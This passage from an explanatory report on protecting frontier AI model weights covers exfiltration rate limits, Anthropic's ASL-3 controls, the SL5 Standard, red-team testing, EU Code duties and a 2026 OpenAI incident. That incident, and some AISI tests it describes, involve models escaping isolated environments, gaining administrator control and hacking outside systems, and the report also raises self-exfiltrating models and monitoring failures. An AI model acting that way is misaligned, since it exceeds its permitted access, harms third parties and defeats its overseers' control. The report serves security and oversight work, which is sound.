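| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 5.6 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | 23 days |

The time needed to steal the weights has fallen from five years to 23 days, well under the eight weeks or so that OpenAI took to uncover its 2026 incident. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined rate at which data leaves all copies of the model, and the developer should base it on the size of a compressed file. For a 500-gigabyte file to take at least two years to steal, the combined rate can't exceed about 63 kilobits per second.

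No popular product could operate under that limit. If each user receives 50 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes of text, each user needs 1,600 bits per second, so a connection of 100 kilobits per second could serve 62 people at once. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second for plain text alone. A thief who managed to hide weights in 1 percent of that traffic could take the full 2 terabytes in under 12 days.

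Such a thief would need control of a great many servers, and the developer could look for answers that don't resemble normal text. A limit on each server is therefore still useful against an attacker who has compromised only a few. The difference between research models and public products may explain much of the disagreement among RAND's experts about rate limits. The experts who favoured limits are probably right about a model that only a few hundred researchers use, while the critics have the better case for a model with a million users online.

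The size of the weights also does not protect the know-how behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of it can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen. A rival with enough computing power might then train a similar model without access to the weights.

### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic is one of the few developers to have published an account of its measures. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protection, but it could no longer rule this out. It said that it had added more than 100 security controls, and described four in some detail:

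- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic restricted the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights. It called these limits preliminary and experimental, and published no figure for them.
- **Two-party control.** An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.
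- **Approved software only.** Employees' devices run only programs on an approved list, which Anthropic said blocks less sophisticated malware.
- **Controlled changes to code.** Some changes to the code for weights and security systems need additional reviews, and all need a cryptographic signature. Claude helps to review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

The limits on outgoing data are the most interesting of these, because RAND does not list a hardware version until SL4. Anthropic's less ambitious version relied on unusual traffic triggering an alert, after which security systems could block the transfer. The company expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". Setting any limit also required it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it reported as an immediate side benefit. It also saw the limits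 as preparation for isolated networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

The ASL-3 standard does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, a category Anthropic defines by access, not skill. A "basic" insider has no access to the systems that process weights, while a "sophisticated" one has such access or can request it. The exclusion therefore covers the employees who use two-party control. The control may well stop some of them anyway, but its more certain benefit under ASL-3 is against an outsider or a basic insider who has taken over one of their accounts.

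Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that its standard anticipated. It also said that it was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls, which is normal for a new security programme, but it didn't say how many there were. An outsider can't judge from the published account how well the weights are protected, because a single exception might cover the system a thief would use.

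Some goals in Anthropic's later security roadmap are easier to check than others. Whether the company's logs cover all critical AI development is a yes-or-no question. The goal of researching stronger security is harder to assess, because the company could finish the research and learn mainly that the protection is very expensive.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND's SL5 list gives little detail on how to build the measures it describes. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began to fill in that detail in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The standard's first revision, dated March 2026, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53 and contains 43 controls from 10 of the catalogue's 20 families.

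These 43 controls are only the ones that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips. Later revisions are meant to add most of the ordinary controls found in existing high-security systems, so a developer could implement the whole first revision and still be well short of SL5. The first revision is also uneven, because ten of its controls, all concerning suppliers and outside developers, mainly refer the reader to another NIST guide.

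The intended user is a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them. This assumption makes extreme isolation conceivable, because a model used only for internal research does not have to serve millions of customers over the internet.

#### Weight enclaves

The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network but can link several of the developer's sites through encrypted lines. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and everything that needs direct access to their weights, including training, inference and research on the models' internals.

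Only approved and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. A researcher would have to write each experiment's program elsewhere and have it tested and signed before running it in the enclave. This would be slow for humans and a much bigger problem for AI systems that propose thousands of experiments. The standard therefore lets a protected model's experiments run in confined environments outside the enclave, under looser rules.

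Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues call this the hard limit that still holds if detection fails, and suggest ways to work within it, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. They say the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary; otherwise, the developer needs other controls. They leave open what the right threshold is and whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a building.

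Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. These requirements could prevent developers from training one model across several sites, which they may want to do when no single site has enough power. In the standard form of such training, each site calculates how every weight should change and shares the results. A full set of changes contains one number for every weight, so at the same precision it is as large as the model. A link fast enough to share it regularly is also fast enough to steal the weights. Compression would reduce the amount of data the sites have to share, but a thief could compress the weights too. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging the changes once a day on physical drives, but call the idea speculative.

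#### Buildings and chips

The rules for buildings come from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors that keeps anyone from following them in. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and they must escort everybody else.

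Computers also give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The standard requires shielding around the facility and again around the racks in each enclave. The shielding around the racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. One reason for this second shield is that an advanced model might deliberately use its hardware's emissions to communicate. It is also unsettled whether weaker shielding would be enough.

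The chips may be the hardest part to obtain. The standard requires AI chips that can block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt all traffic to other chips, resist physical tampering and run only signed code. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area in the host's main processor for some of these functions, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Chip designers have to include these features before they finalise a design, so a developer needs to request them several years before the chips go on sale.

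Even with signed code, an attacker who controls the host may be able to leak the weights by running several approved operations in an order that nobody intended. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could enforce an approved sequence, or that developers could combine operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks are safe. They say it is an open question whether either method is practical for training and research.

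#### People and incoming data

Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and interviewers also speak to staff at the top two levels and their referees. The company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But a private company can use only sources it can legally access, and some of the planned monitoring may conflict with privacy law in California and Illinois. Private vetting is probably not enough against the most capable states, according to the paper, which lists this first among its open questions.

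The second is incoming data. An isolated network still needs text, code and other material from outside, and some of it might carry hidden instructions or examples that corrupt a model during training. The standard requires the developer to hold all such data in a separate area until it passes screening. According to the standard, even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so an SL5 network would have a known weakness where data enters.

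The third major question is whether even two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, can protect a long-distance link against a state attacker. If they can't, a developer may have to put its whole operation at one site.

#### Its value as a benchmark

The overlay format makes many of these requirements checkable. An assessor can see whether two encryption devices come from different manufacturers, or whether a room has windows. But the first revision often leaves the blanks in SP 800-53 empty on the points that matter most for theft, so the developer chooses the bandwidth limit, which actions need two people's approval, and how often to test whether data can get out. The developer's chief security officer or site manager also accredits the buildings, whereas a government official would accredit an intelligence facility. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification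 provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides little, since the officer works for the company that paid for the building and wants to use it.

### Could anyone build it?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", although it had deliberately left out measures that would need new science. The obstacle was engineering that nobody had yet done, above all for models connected to the internet. RAND thought implementing all the measures would probably also require help from national security agencies. Some of what a developer needs is unavailable to private companies. Thiergart and colleagues give two examples: the strongest class of encryption device, which the NSA certifies for governments and their contractors, and a US programme of trusted chip factories.

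Developers still seem to have far to go. In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. She noted that no company states its level publicly, so her estimate is one well-informed person's impression.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo published by the think tank IFP, proposes that the US government take on much of the work. It argues that companies will underinvest, partly because of competition and partly because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft or a hidden flaw. The government-wide effort would last two to three years. Agencies would first study whether a highly secure AI data centre is feasible, then build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could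 also house a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale facilities would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners, at a cost of "tens of billions" of dollars.

That is the main cost figure available, and it covers construction. The SL5 Standard contains no estimate of what its controls would cost or how much they would slow research. This is a serious omission because the RAND experts' sharpest disputes about SL4 and SL5 were over measures that seemed likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. A cautious board might accept isolation that slowed research by 5 percent, but hardly any company would accept half the pace while its competitors carried on as before.

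The sceptics' best argument is the burden on staff. AI companies recruit people who expect to try an idea the same afternoon, and the SL5 Standard would put many of them in windowless rooms without their phones, waiting for someone to sign their code. Other sceptics doubt that any of it would work. They argue that a state that made stealing one model's weights a top national priority would succeed within a couple of years whatever the developer did, and that the only real defence is not to build the model. Nobody can test that claim directly, but it concerns an extreme case, and even the SL5 goal allows for some successful attacks. Measures that fail against the most determined attack could still defeat many lesser ones.

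The task force replies to the first group that it isn't asking anyone to work under these restrictions now. It wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. On this view, a company can postpone the rules that annoy researchers but not the work on buildings and chips, because a shielded data centre can't be built in six months. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the project, warns that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has been automated.

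The reply is persuasive about timing. RAND estimates that the hardest defences will take around five years, which, counted from 2024, also means 2029, and OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A company that waits until it has such a system before ordering the building will have nowhere secure to put it. Preparation also reduces productivity far less than full isolation does, so a company can justify it even if it thinks it will probably never activate SL5.

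But somebody has to pay for special buildings and chips that may never serve their purpose. Having the option also doesn't settle who will use it, since the pressure from competitors will be just as strong when a company has to decide. The standard's acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer as contributors, but they state that a listing does not imply endorsement, and being listed doesn't commit either company to building anything.

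The six months it takes to put SL5 in place are a risk, because a state that expects a company to isolate its best model has a strong reason to steal it first, and may already have access to the old network. SL5 would protect models trained afterwards, but it could not recover a stolen copy. A company that relies on the option would therefore have to activate it at least six months before it has a model worth that much protection, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

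## Testing whether a level has been reached

A developer that has implemented every measure on RAND's SL3 list still has to show that crime syndicates and insiders would probably fail to steal the weights. Several kinds of evidence can support this claim, but each covers only part of it.

| Evidence | How it works | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | An auditor compares records and settings with written requirements | The listed measures exist and worked in the cases sampled | Copies of the weights outside the audit's scope; flaws that no requirement mentions |
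| External security review | Specialists study the design with the company's help | Weak points in the design, such as two "independent" layers that share a login system | Whether staff and machines behave as designed |
| Penetration test | Testers look for flaws in an agreed set of systems, usually for days or weeks | Specific flaws that an attacker could use | Routes through any other system |
| Red team matched to an attacker class | A team pursues a goal, such as copying the weights, with that class's people, time and money | Whether one such attack succeeds and whether anyone notices | Attacks that the team could not or may not try |
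| Bug bounty | The company pays outsiders who report flaws | Flaws in systems that outsiders can reach | Internal systems; finders who sell to someone else |
| Staff integrity test | The company stages an improper offer or request | Whether staff refuse and report it | How they would respond to a patient, well-prepared recruiter |
| Incident history | The company examines how its defences performed in real attacks | Failures of detection and response that exercises rarely reproduce | Attacks that nobody detected |

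Penetration tests and red team exercises are easy to confuse. Penetration testers get a list of systems and report every flaw they can find, while a red team chooses its own route of attack, usually without warning the staff who watch for intruders. A developer could do well in a penetration test of its login system and then lose its weights to a red team that got in through a contractor.

Testing a claim of SL3 requires at least two red team exercises, because RAND's OC3 class of attackers includes both syndicates and insiders. In one exercise, about ten experienced attackers start with no access, and in the other, the team starts with an employee's account and building pass. The developer can store a dummy file of the same size alongside the real weights for the team to try to steal.

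Testers can't lawfully stage every attack. They can try to follow an employee through a door if the company agrees, but they can't blackmail the employee or break into a supplier that hasn't consented. Many physical, supply chain and human intelligence attacks are feasible mainly for states, so staged attacks leave more of a company's claim to have reached the level untested at SL4 than at SL2.

### What a failed attack proves

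An OC3 red team could attack a developer for several months and never reach the weights even if the system is weak, because an attacker with a 60 percent chance of success still fails 40 percent of the time.

If n independent operations each have probability p of succeeding, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. RAND applied its 20 percent threshold for infeasible attacks to single steps, but a 20 percent limit on the success of a whole operation is also a reasonable reading of "can likely thwart". To rule out a chance of theft above 20 percent with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs 0.8ⁿ to be below 0.05, which takes 14 failed operations in a row.

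At RAND's maximum budgets, 14 OC3 operations would cost $14 million, and 14 OC4 operations would cost $140 million and take 1,400 person-years. The failed attacks would be weaker evidence if the same team ran every operation, because it would tend to repeat the same methods and miss the same weaknesses. Hardly any developer will pay for such a programme, so counting failed attacks can't show that a developer has reached the higher levels.

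A failed attack is even weaker evidence that the system would stop a stronger attacker. Suppose a board thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its system could stop a state. Suppose also that an OC3 team would fail 95 percent of the time if the system could stop a state, and 85 percent if it could not. After one failed OC3 attack, the board should raise its estimate to only 53 percent. A successful attack should lower it to 25 percent. Successes are more informative because RAND's classes are cumulative.

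Knowing why a red team's attack failed is often more useful than knowing only that it failed. If the team ran out of time, a state with a year to work might well have succeeded. If the team took over an administrator's account and still couldn't remove the dummy file, because hardware limited outgoing data, a stronger attacker may face the same obstacle. A good red team report explains how far the team got, what stopped it and what it would have tried with ten times the budget.

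According to OpenAI, its models escaped in July 2026 from an isolated environment it had tested and validated, by combining previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. The earlier tests may have been competent, but they were a poor guide to how the environment would hold up against an attacker that could find flaws the testers had missed.

### Who could certify a RAND level

RAND's benchmarks have no pass mark, so they do not provide a basis for accredited certification like that for ISO/IEC 27001. A security firm can still examine a developer and conclude that it meets SL3, but this is the firm's professional opinion, and another firm could apply the same benchmarks differently. The reliability of an "SL3 certificate" therefore depends on who wrote the criteria and who vetted the assessor. Thiergart observed that no company states its level publicly, so the question may not come up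 often for now.

In updates to its first disclosure of the 2026 incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had helped validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models did in its own network and in Hugging Face's. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, separately assessed the models' behaviour and published their own report. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the capabilities of its model Astra.

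CrowdStrike checked the history of one incident, METR and Redwood Research studied why the models acted as they did, and the capability tests measure what Astra could do to other people's systems. None of this is an outside assessment of whether a syndicate could steal OpenAI's weights. Developers may well commission confidential reviews of their weight security, and they could publish the reviewer's name, the dates, the systems covered and the overall conclusion without helping an attacker much.

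### How precise the promises are

Outsiders can check how much a developer has promised, because the safety frameworks are public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement.

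Stelling and colleagues use "containment" to mean information security that prevents a model from being stolen or exfiltrating itself. They look for an if-then rule that links a measurable sign of danger to a measurable degree of protection. A rule for weights might require any model that can help novices make a biological weapon to have protection that stops OC3 attackers. The developer should explain why that protection keeps the remaining risk acceptable, and should commit to pausing if it can't provide that protection.

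The table gives their results. The "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best real company on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation, including thresholds for containment | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment, including containment measures | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
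| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The rows on thresholds and measures also cover safeguards against misuse, but several of the findings apply directly to weight security. Companies tended to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance, which gives an assessor almost nothing to test now. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

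The scores measure companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues caution may not reflect practice. A developer with excellent security but a vague policy would score badly. The study also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Its criteria build on an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, so a company that disagrees with his approach will tend to score lower. Anthropic and Google have revised their frameworks since the study appeared, so the figures describe the field in late 2025.

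### What incidents reveal

A real attack tests things that exercises seldom reproduce, such as how a tired engineer reacts to a confusing alert. OpenAI had several chances to stop its models before they broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

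According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared software service. They took the service offline, revoked credentials and tightened its settings. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the public internet.

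OpenAI had monitoring and an on-call response team, both of which an auditor could have confirmed. The monitoring worked in June, but the response failed when people had to recognise what the alert meant and decide whether to interrupt valuable work. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI made contact. An assessor should ask for records of how staff handled recent alerts, as well as proof that the alerts exist.

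*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Meta's model got onto the internet and hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Outside testing, which is supposed to provide assurance, can therefore also create a new point of failure. OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to its own testing partners.

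These were failures to contain models, not thefts of weights. They matter for weight security because a model would have to get past the same barriers to copy itself out, and a thief inside the research network would also have to get data out of it.

#### What OpenAI changed

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. It announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for success) for the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

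The technical report followed on 26 August. Its most relevant changes for weights were these:

- **Copies.** OpenAI moved the versions of the model family chiefly responsible into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.
- **Outgoing data.** It began restricting research clusters to approved destinations, with detection of exfiltration and of unusual volumes on the connections that remain.
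- **Isolation.** High-risk code must run in isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls.
- **Response.** For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- **Testing.** OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environment regularly.

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family was shut down and its weights were locked, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. If a company can overlook a copy for six days during an emergency, an assessor should check the company's register of copies by searching for weights independently.

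When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it described monitoring of the model's full record of work, including its reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The estimate is encouraging but may be too favourable for an unfamiliar attack, because OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve its retrospective monitoring. Monitoring a model's reasoning also does little to stop a human thief, so limits on outgoing data matter more in that case.

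### AI attackers and RAND's classes

The incident also raises a difficulty for RAND's scale. OpenAI concluded that defenders should no longer assume that a sophisticated operation needs continuous human direction or is limited by human attention and coordination. RAND's classes largely depend on these assumptions because they measure attackers in people, months and dollars.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has since tested how well AI models can attack a network without human help. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest it has used so far. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through threat modelling and a security review, and contained no planted way in, so the models had to find and exploit a route themselves.

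*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). That result implies, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent under the same conditions. The model's median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

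The conditions favoured the attacker in three ways:

- AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. An ordinary customer would not get the same help, though someone with stolen weights could remove the safeguards.
- Nobody was defending the network, so the models did not have to avoid a security team that might cut them off.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

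The result is good evidence that a carefully designed network won't stop such a model if nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence about a developer with an alert security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports the same conclusion. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evading detection. GPT-6 Astra also did not succeed against fully hardened targets. If evasion really is improving more slowly, monitoring deserves a larger share of a developer's security budget.

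The price of $168 a run still undermines RAND's classes, because an OC1 budget would pay for five runs and an OC3 budget for almost 6,000. These figures leave out the cost of getting a capable model without safeguards. Getting one may be the hardest part for an amateur today, but it will become easier as open models improve.

Cheap hacking makes an amateur as good as a professional team at some of RAND's 38 attack vectors, but still hopeless at others. A model can search for software flaws all night for very little money, but it can't physically enter a data centre, and $168 doesn't buy the access to telecommunications networks that states have had for decades. Experts could reflect this in RAND's table by rescoring the vectors, raising the lower attacker classes' scores on hacking and leaving their scores on burglary and bribery much the same.

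A red team can no longer work out how strong an attack to mount from an attacker's headcount or budget. A claim to have reached a level should name the tools attackers are assumed to have, for example "SL3 against attackers with the best AI models available in December 2026". The red team should have the same models, with safeguards removed, because a team limited to tools from 2024 would test the system only against attacks that were possible then.

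Test results also go out of date faster. OpenAI's models solved 27 percent of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76 percent that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Eight months later, two models were completing the hardest simulation every time. A developer that tests its defences once a year could miss that entire change.

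### Whether defenders keep up

Defenders can use the same models, so the balance need not shift towards thieves. AI is already finding flaws very quickly. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. A frontier developer also has an advantage over a hospital or a bank, because it can use its best model on its own defences before outsiders have access to it. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon.

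The NCSC's Dave Chismon nevertheless argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's server, but a developer that lets an agent rewrite its network rules risks stopping a training run, so people have to check the changes, which takes time. A defender also has to fix a flaw everywhere it occurs, including in suppliers' products, while a thief needs only one unfixed instance.

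In September there was still no rise in attacks comparable to the rise in software fixes. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, all exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This suggests that AI-assisted attacks have so far mainly harmed organisations that neglect basic security. A frontier developer that has fixed these weaknesses may well be withstanding attacks by criminals. The NCSC's observations are less reassuring about states, because their best operations are the least likely to appear in such reports.

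So the defenders' reply is plausible for software flaws, but it depends on how a developer uses its models, because access to Astra does not protect weights by itself. A developer that wants credit for AI-assisted defence should be able to show how often its agents test the systems that hold weights, what they have found and how long each repair took. AI helps less against a dishonest employee who uses legitimate access, so it does not replace two-person approval or a limit on outgoing data.

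### Questions to ask about a developer's claim

- **Which attackers does the claim cover?** It should say whether it includes senior staff and employees whom a foreign state has recruited, and which AI tools it assumes attackers have.
- **Does it refer to the goal or the measures?** If the developer has only compared itself with RAND's list, ask which measures are missing and what replaces them.
- **Where are the copies?** The evidence should cover every place that holds weights, including partners' data centres, and someone should have searched for copies missing from the register.
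- **Who did the testing?** Ask who paid them, what they were forbidden to try and whether they could report to the board without management's approval.
- **How strong was the test?** Ask about the red team's people, time, money, starting access and AI models, and whether the staff on duty knew it was coming.
- **What stopped the attack?** A hardware limit is better evidence than a deadline.
- **How did staff handle the last serious alert?** The time from the alert to a decision matters as much as the time to detection.
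- **What has changed since?** New models, suppliers and network connections can all make a test result obsolete, as can better attackers.
- **Which measures are already working?** Planned ones should not count towards the level.

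## What the EU Code of Practice and US state laws require

Developers used to choose whether to describe how they protect their model weights. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to do so, and New York will from January 2027. None of these laws refers to a RAND security level, although a draft of the EU's rules did.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". Independent experts supplied the detail in the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice, published in July 2025 (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Signing is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways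 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

### The duties in order

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a signatory must protect its models well enough that the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. This duty applies throughout the model's lifecycle, including training, until the weights become publicly available for download or the developer securely deletes them.

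The signatory begins by writing a Security Goal (Measure 6.1), which states the attackers its protection is meant to stop. It can't choose them freely. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the glossary defines the first two:

- Non-state external threats are operations roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target.
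- Insider threats include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and models that exfiltrate themselves. Accidental leaks count too.

The first definition repeats RAND's description of a crime syndicate in its OC3 class almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars. Together, the two definitions cover the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. A Security Goal that excluded sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does, would therefore fall short of the Code's minimum.

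The signatory must then put in place appropriate measures to meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4 (Measure 6.2). The appendix pairs each objective with at least one measure.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Main listed measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login; filtering of suspicious email; rules for removable media; regular software updates |
| Stored and running weights | A register of every device and location that holds weights; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys on a dedicated security chip; decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing "as appropriate"; restricted and inspected data centres |
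| Interfaces to the weights | Explicit authorisation of each person and program, checked at least every six months; security reviews of interface code; limits on output; few people with unhardened access |
| Insiders | Background checks; training in recognising and reporting threats; isolated environments for models; checks of training data for tampering |
| Assurance | External security reviews; red teaming; bug bounties; integrity tests of staff; intrusion detection; a response team |

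A signatory may replace a listed measure, for example because it doesn't suit the company's infrastructure, if the substitute achieves the same objective. It may also phase measures in as the model becomes more capable. Unlike RAND's lists, the Code specifies what a substitute must achieve, although an objective such as "reduction of the risk of insider threats" can be interpreted in very different ways.

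The appendix doesn't match any one RAND level. It includes confidential computing, an SL4 measure, but omits approval by more than one person, which RAND lists at SL3. A signatory could therefore adopt every listed measure and still let a single administrator copy the weights. That signatory would arguably still breach the Code, because the measures have to meet a goal that includes protection against insiders, but an assessor who checked only the listed measures would miss the problem.

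The provision for independent testing is also weak. The appendix calls for outside validation of security "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer makes that judgement itself. A company with a large security team can easily conclude that its expertise is adequate.

### What the AI Office receives

The signatory explains this in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain the Security Goal, every security measure in place, an account of how the measures meet the goal, and a justification for each substitute measure. The account must cover how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report", which is the final chapter's only mention of RAND.

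A developer that hasn't followed RAND's lists can comply by describing how its approach differs. It must also attach any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office receives the document unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Signatories must normally provide an updated report every six months for their most capable models.

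The Model Report is due when the model goes on the market, but the weights may have been worth stealing for months by then. The AI Office gets some earlier warning from the developer's Safety and Security Framework, which describes in general terms the protection planned for each tier of risk and estimates when the developer will reach the next tier. Those estimates matter because some security measures take a long time to build. But a developer doesn't have to submit a Model Report for a model it never places on the market, and a company close to automating its own research might keep its most valuable model for internal use.

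If weights are stolen, the signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. The same deadline applies if it suspects the theft "with reasonable likelihood". Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, as well as their transfer, so a developer can't wait for proof that the weights were transferred. But the five days begin only when the developer knows of or suspects the exfiltration, and recognising an intrusion can take weeks, as it did in OpenAI's 2026 incident.

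### How SL3 left the text

The Commission published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) on 11 March 2025. The draft committed signatories to stopping well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders "so as to meet at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". If signatories reasonably foresaw attacks at RAND's OC4 level, they also had to research and implement protection in line with at least SL4.

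The draft was itself a compromise. The second draft had drawn 336 survey submissions, and the chairs said they had received feedback about the "prescriptiveness" of its security measures. They did not identify who had objected. They replaced the required measures with an outcome, the SL3 goal, and turned the measures into illustrative examples.

The final text reversed much of that arrangement.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
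|---|---|---|
| Goal | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent | The signatory writes its own, with a minimum set of attackers |
| Listed measures | Illustrative examples | Required unless the signatory substitutes an equivalent |
| State attackers | SL4 if the signatory reasonably foresees OC4 attacks | Covered if "expected", with no level named |
| General standards | Measures "shall accord with" standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53 | The signatory reports how far it aligns with relevant standards |
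| What is protected | Weights, training data, training code and algorithmic insights | Models and their physical infrastructure |
| Public description of security | As detailed as possible without weakening security | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

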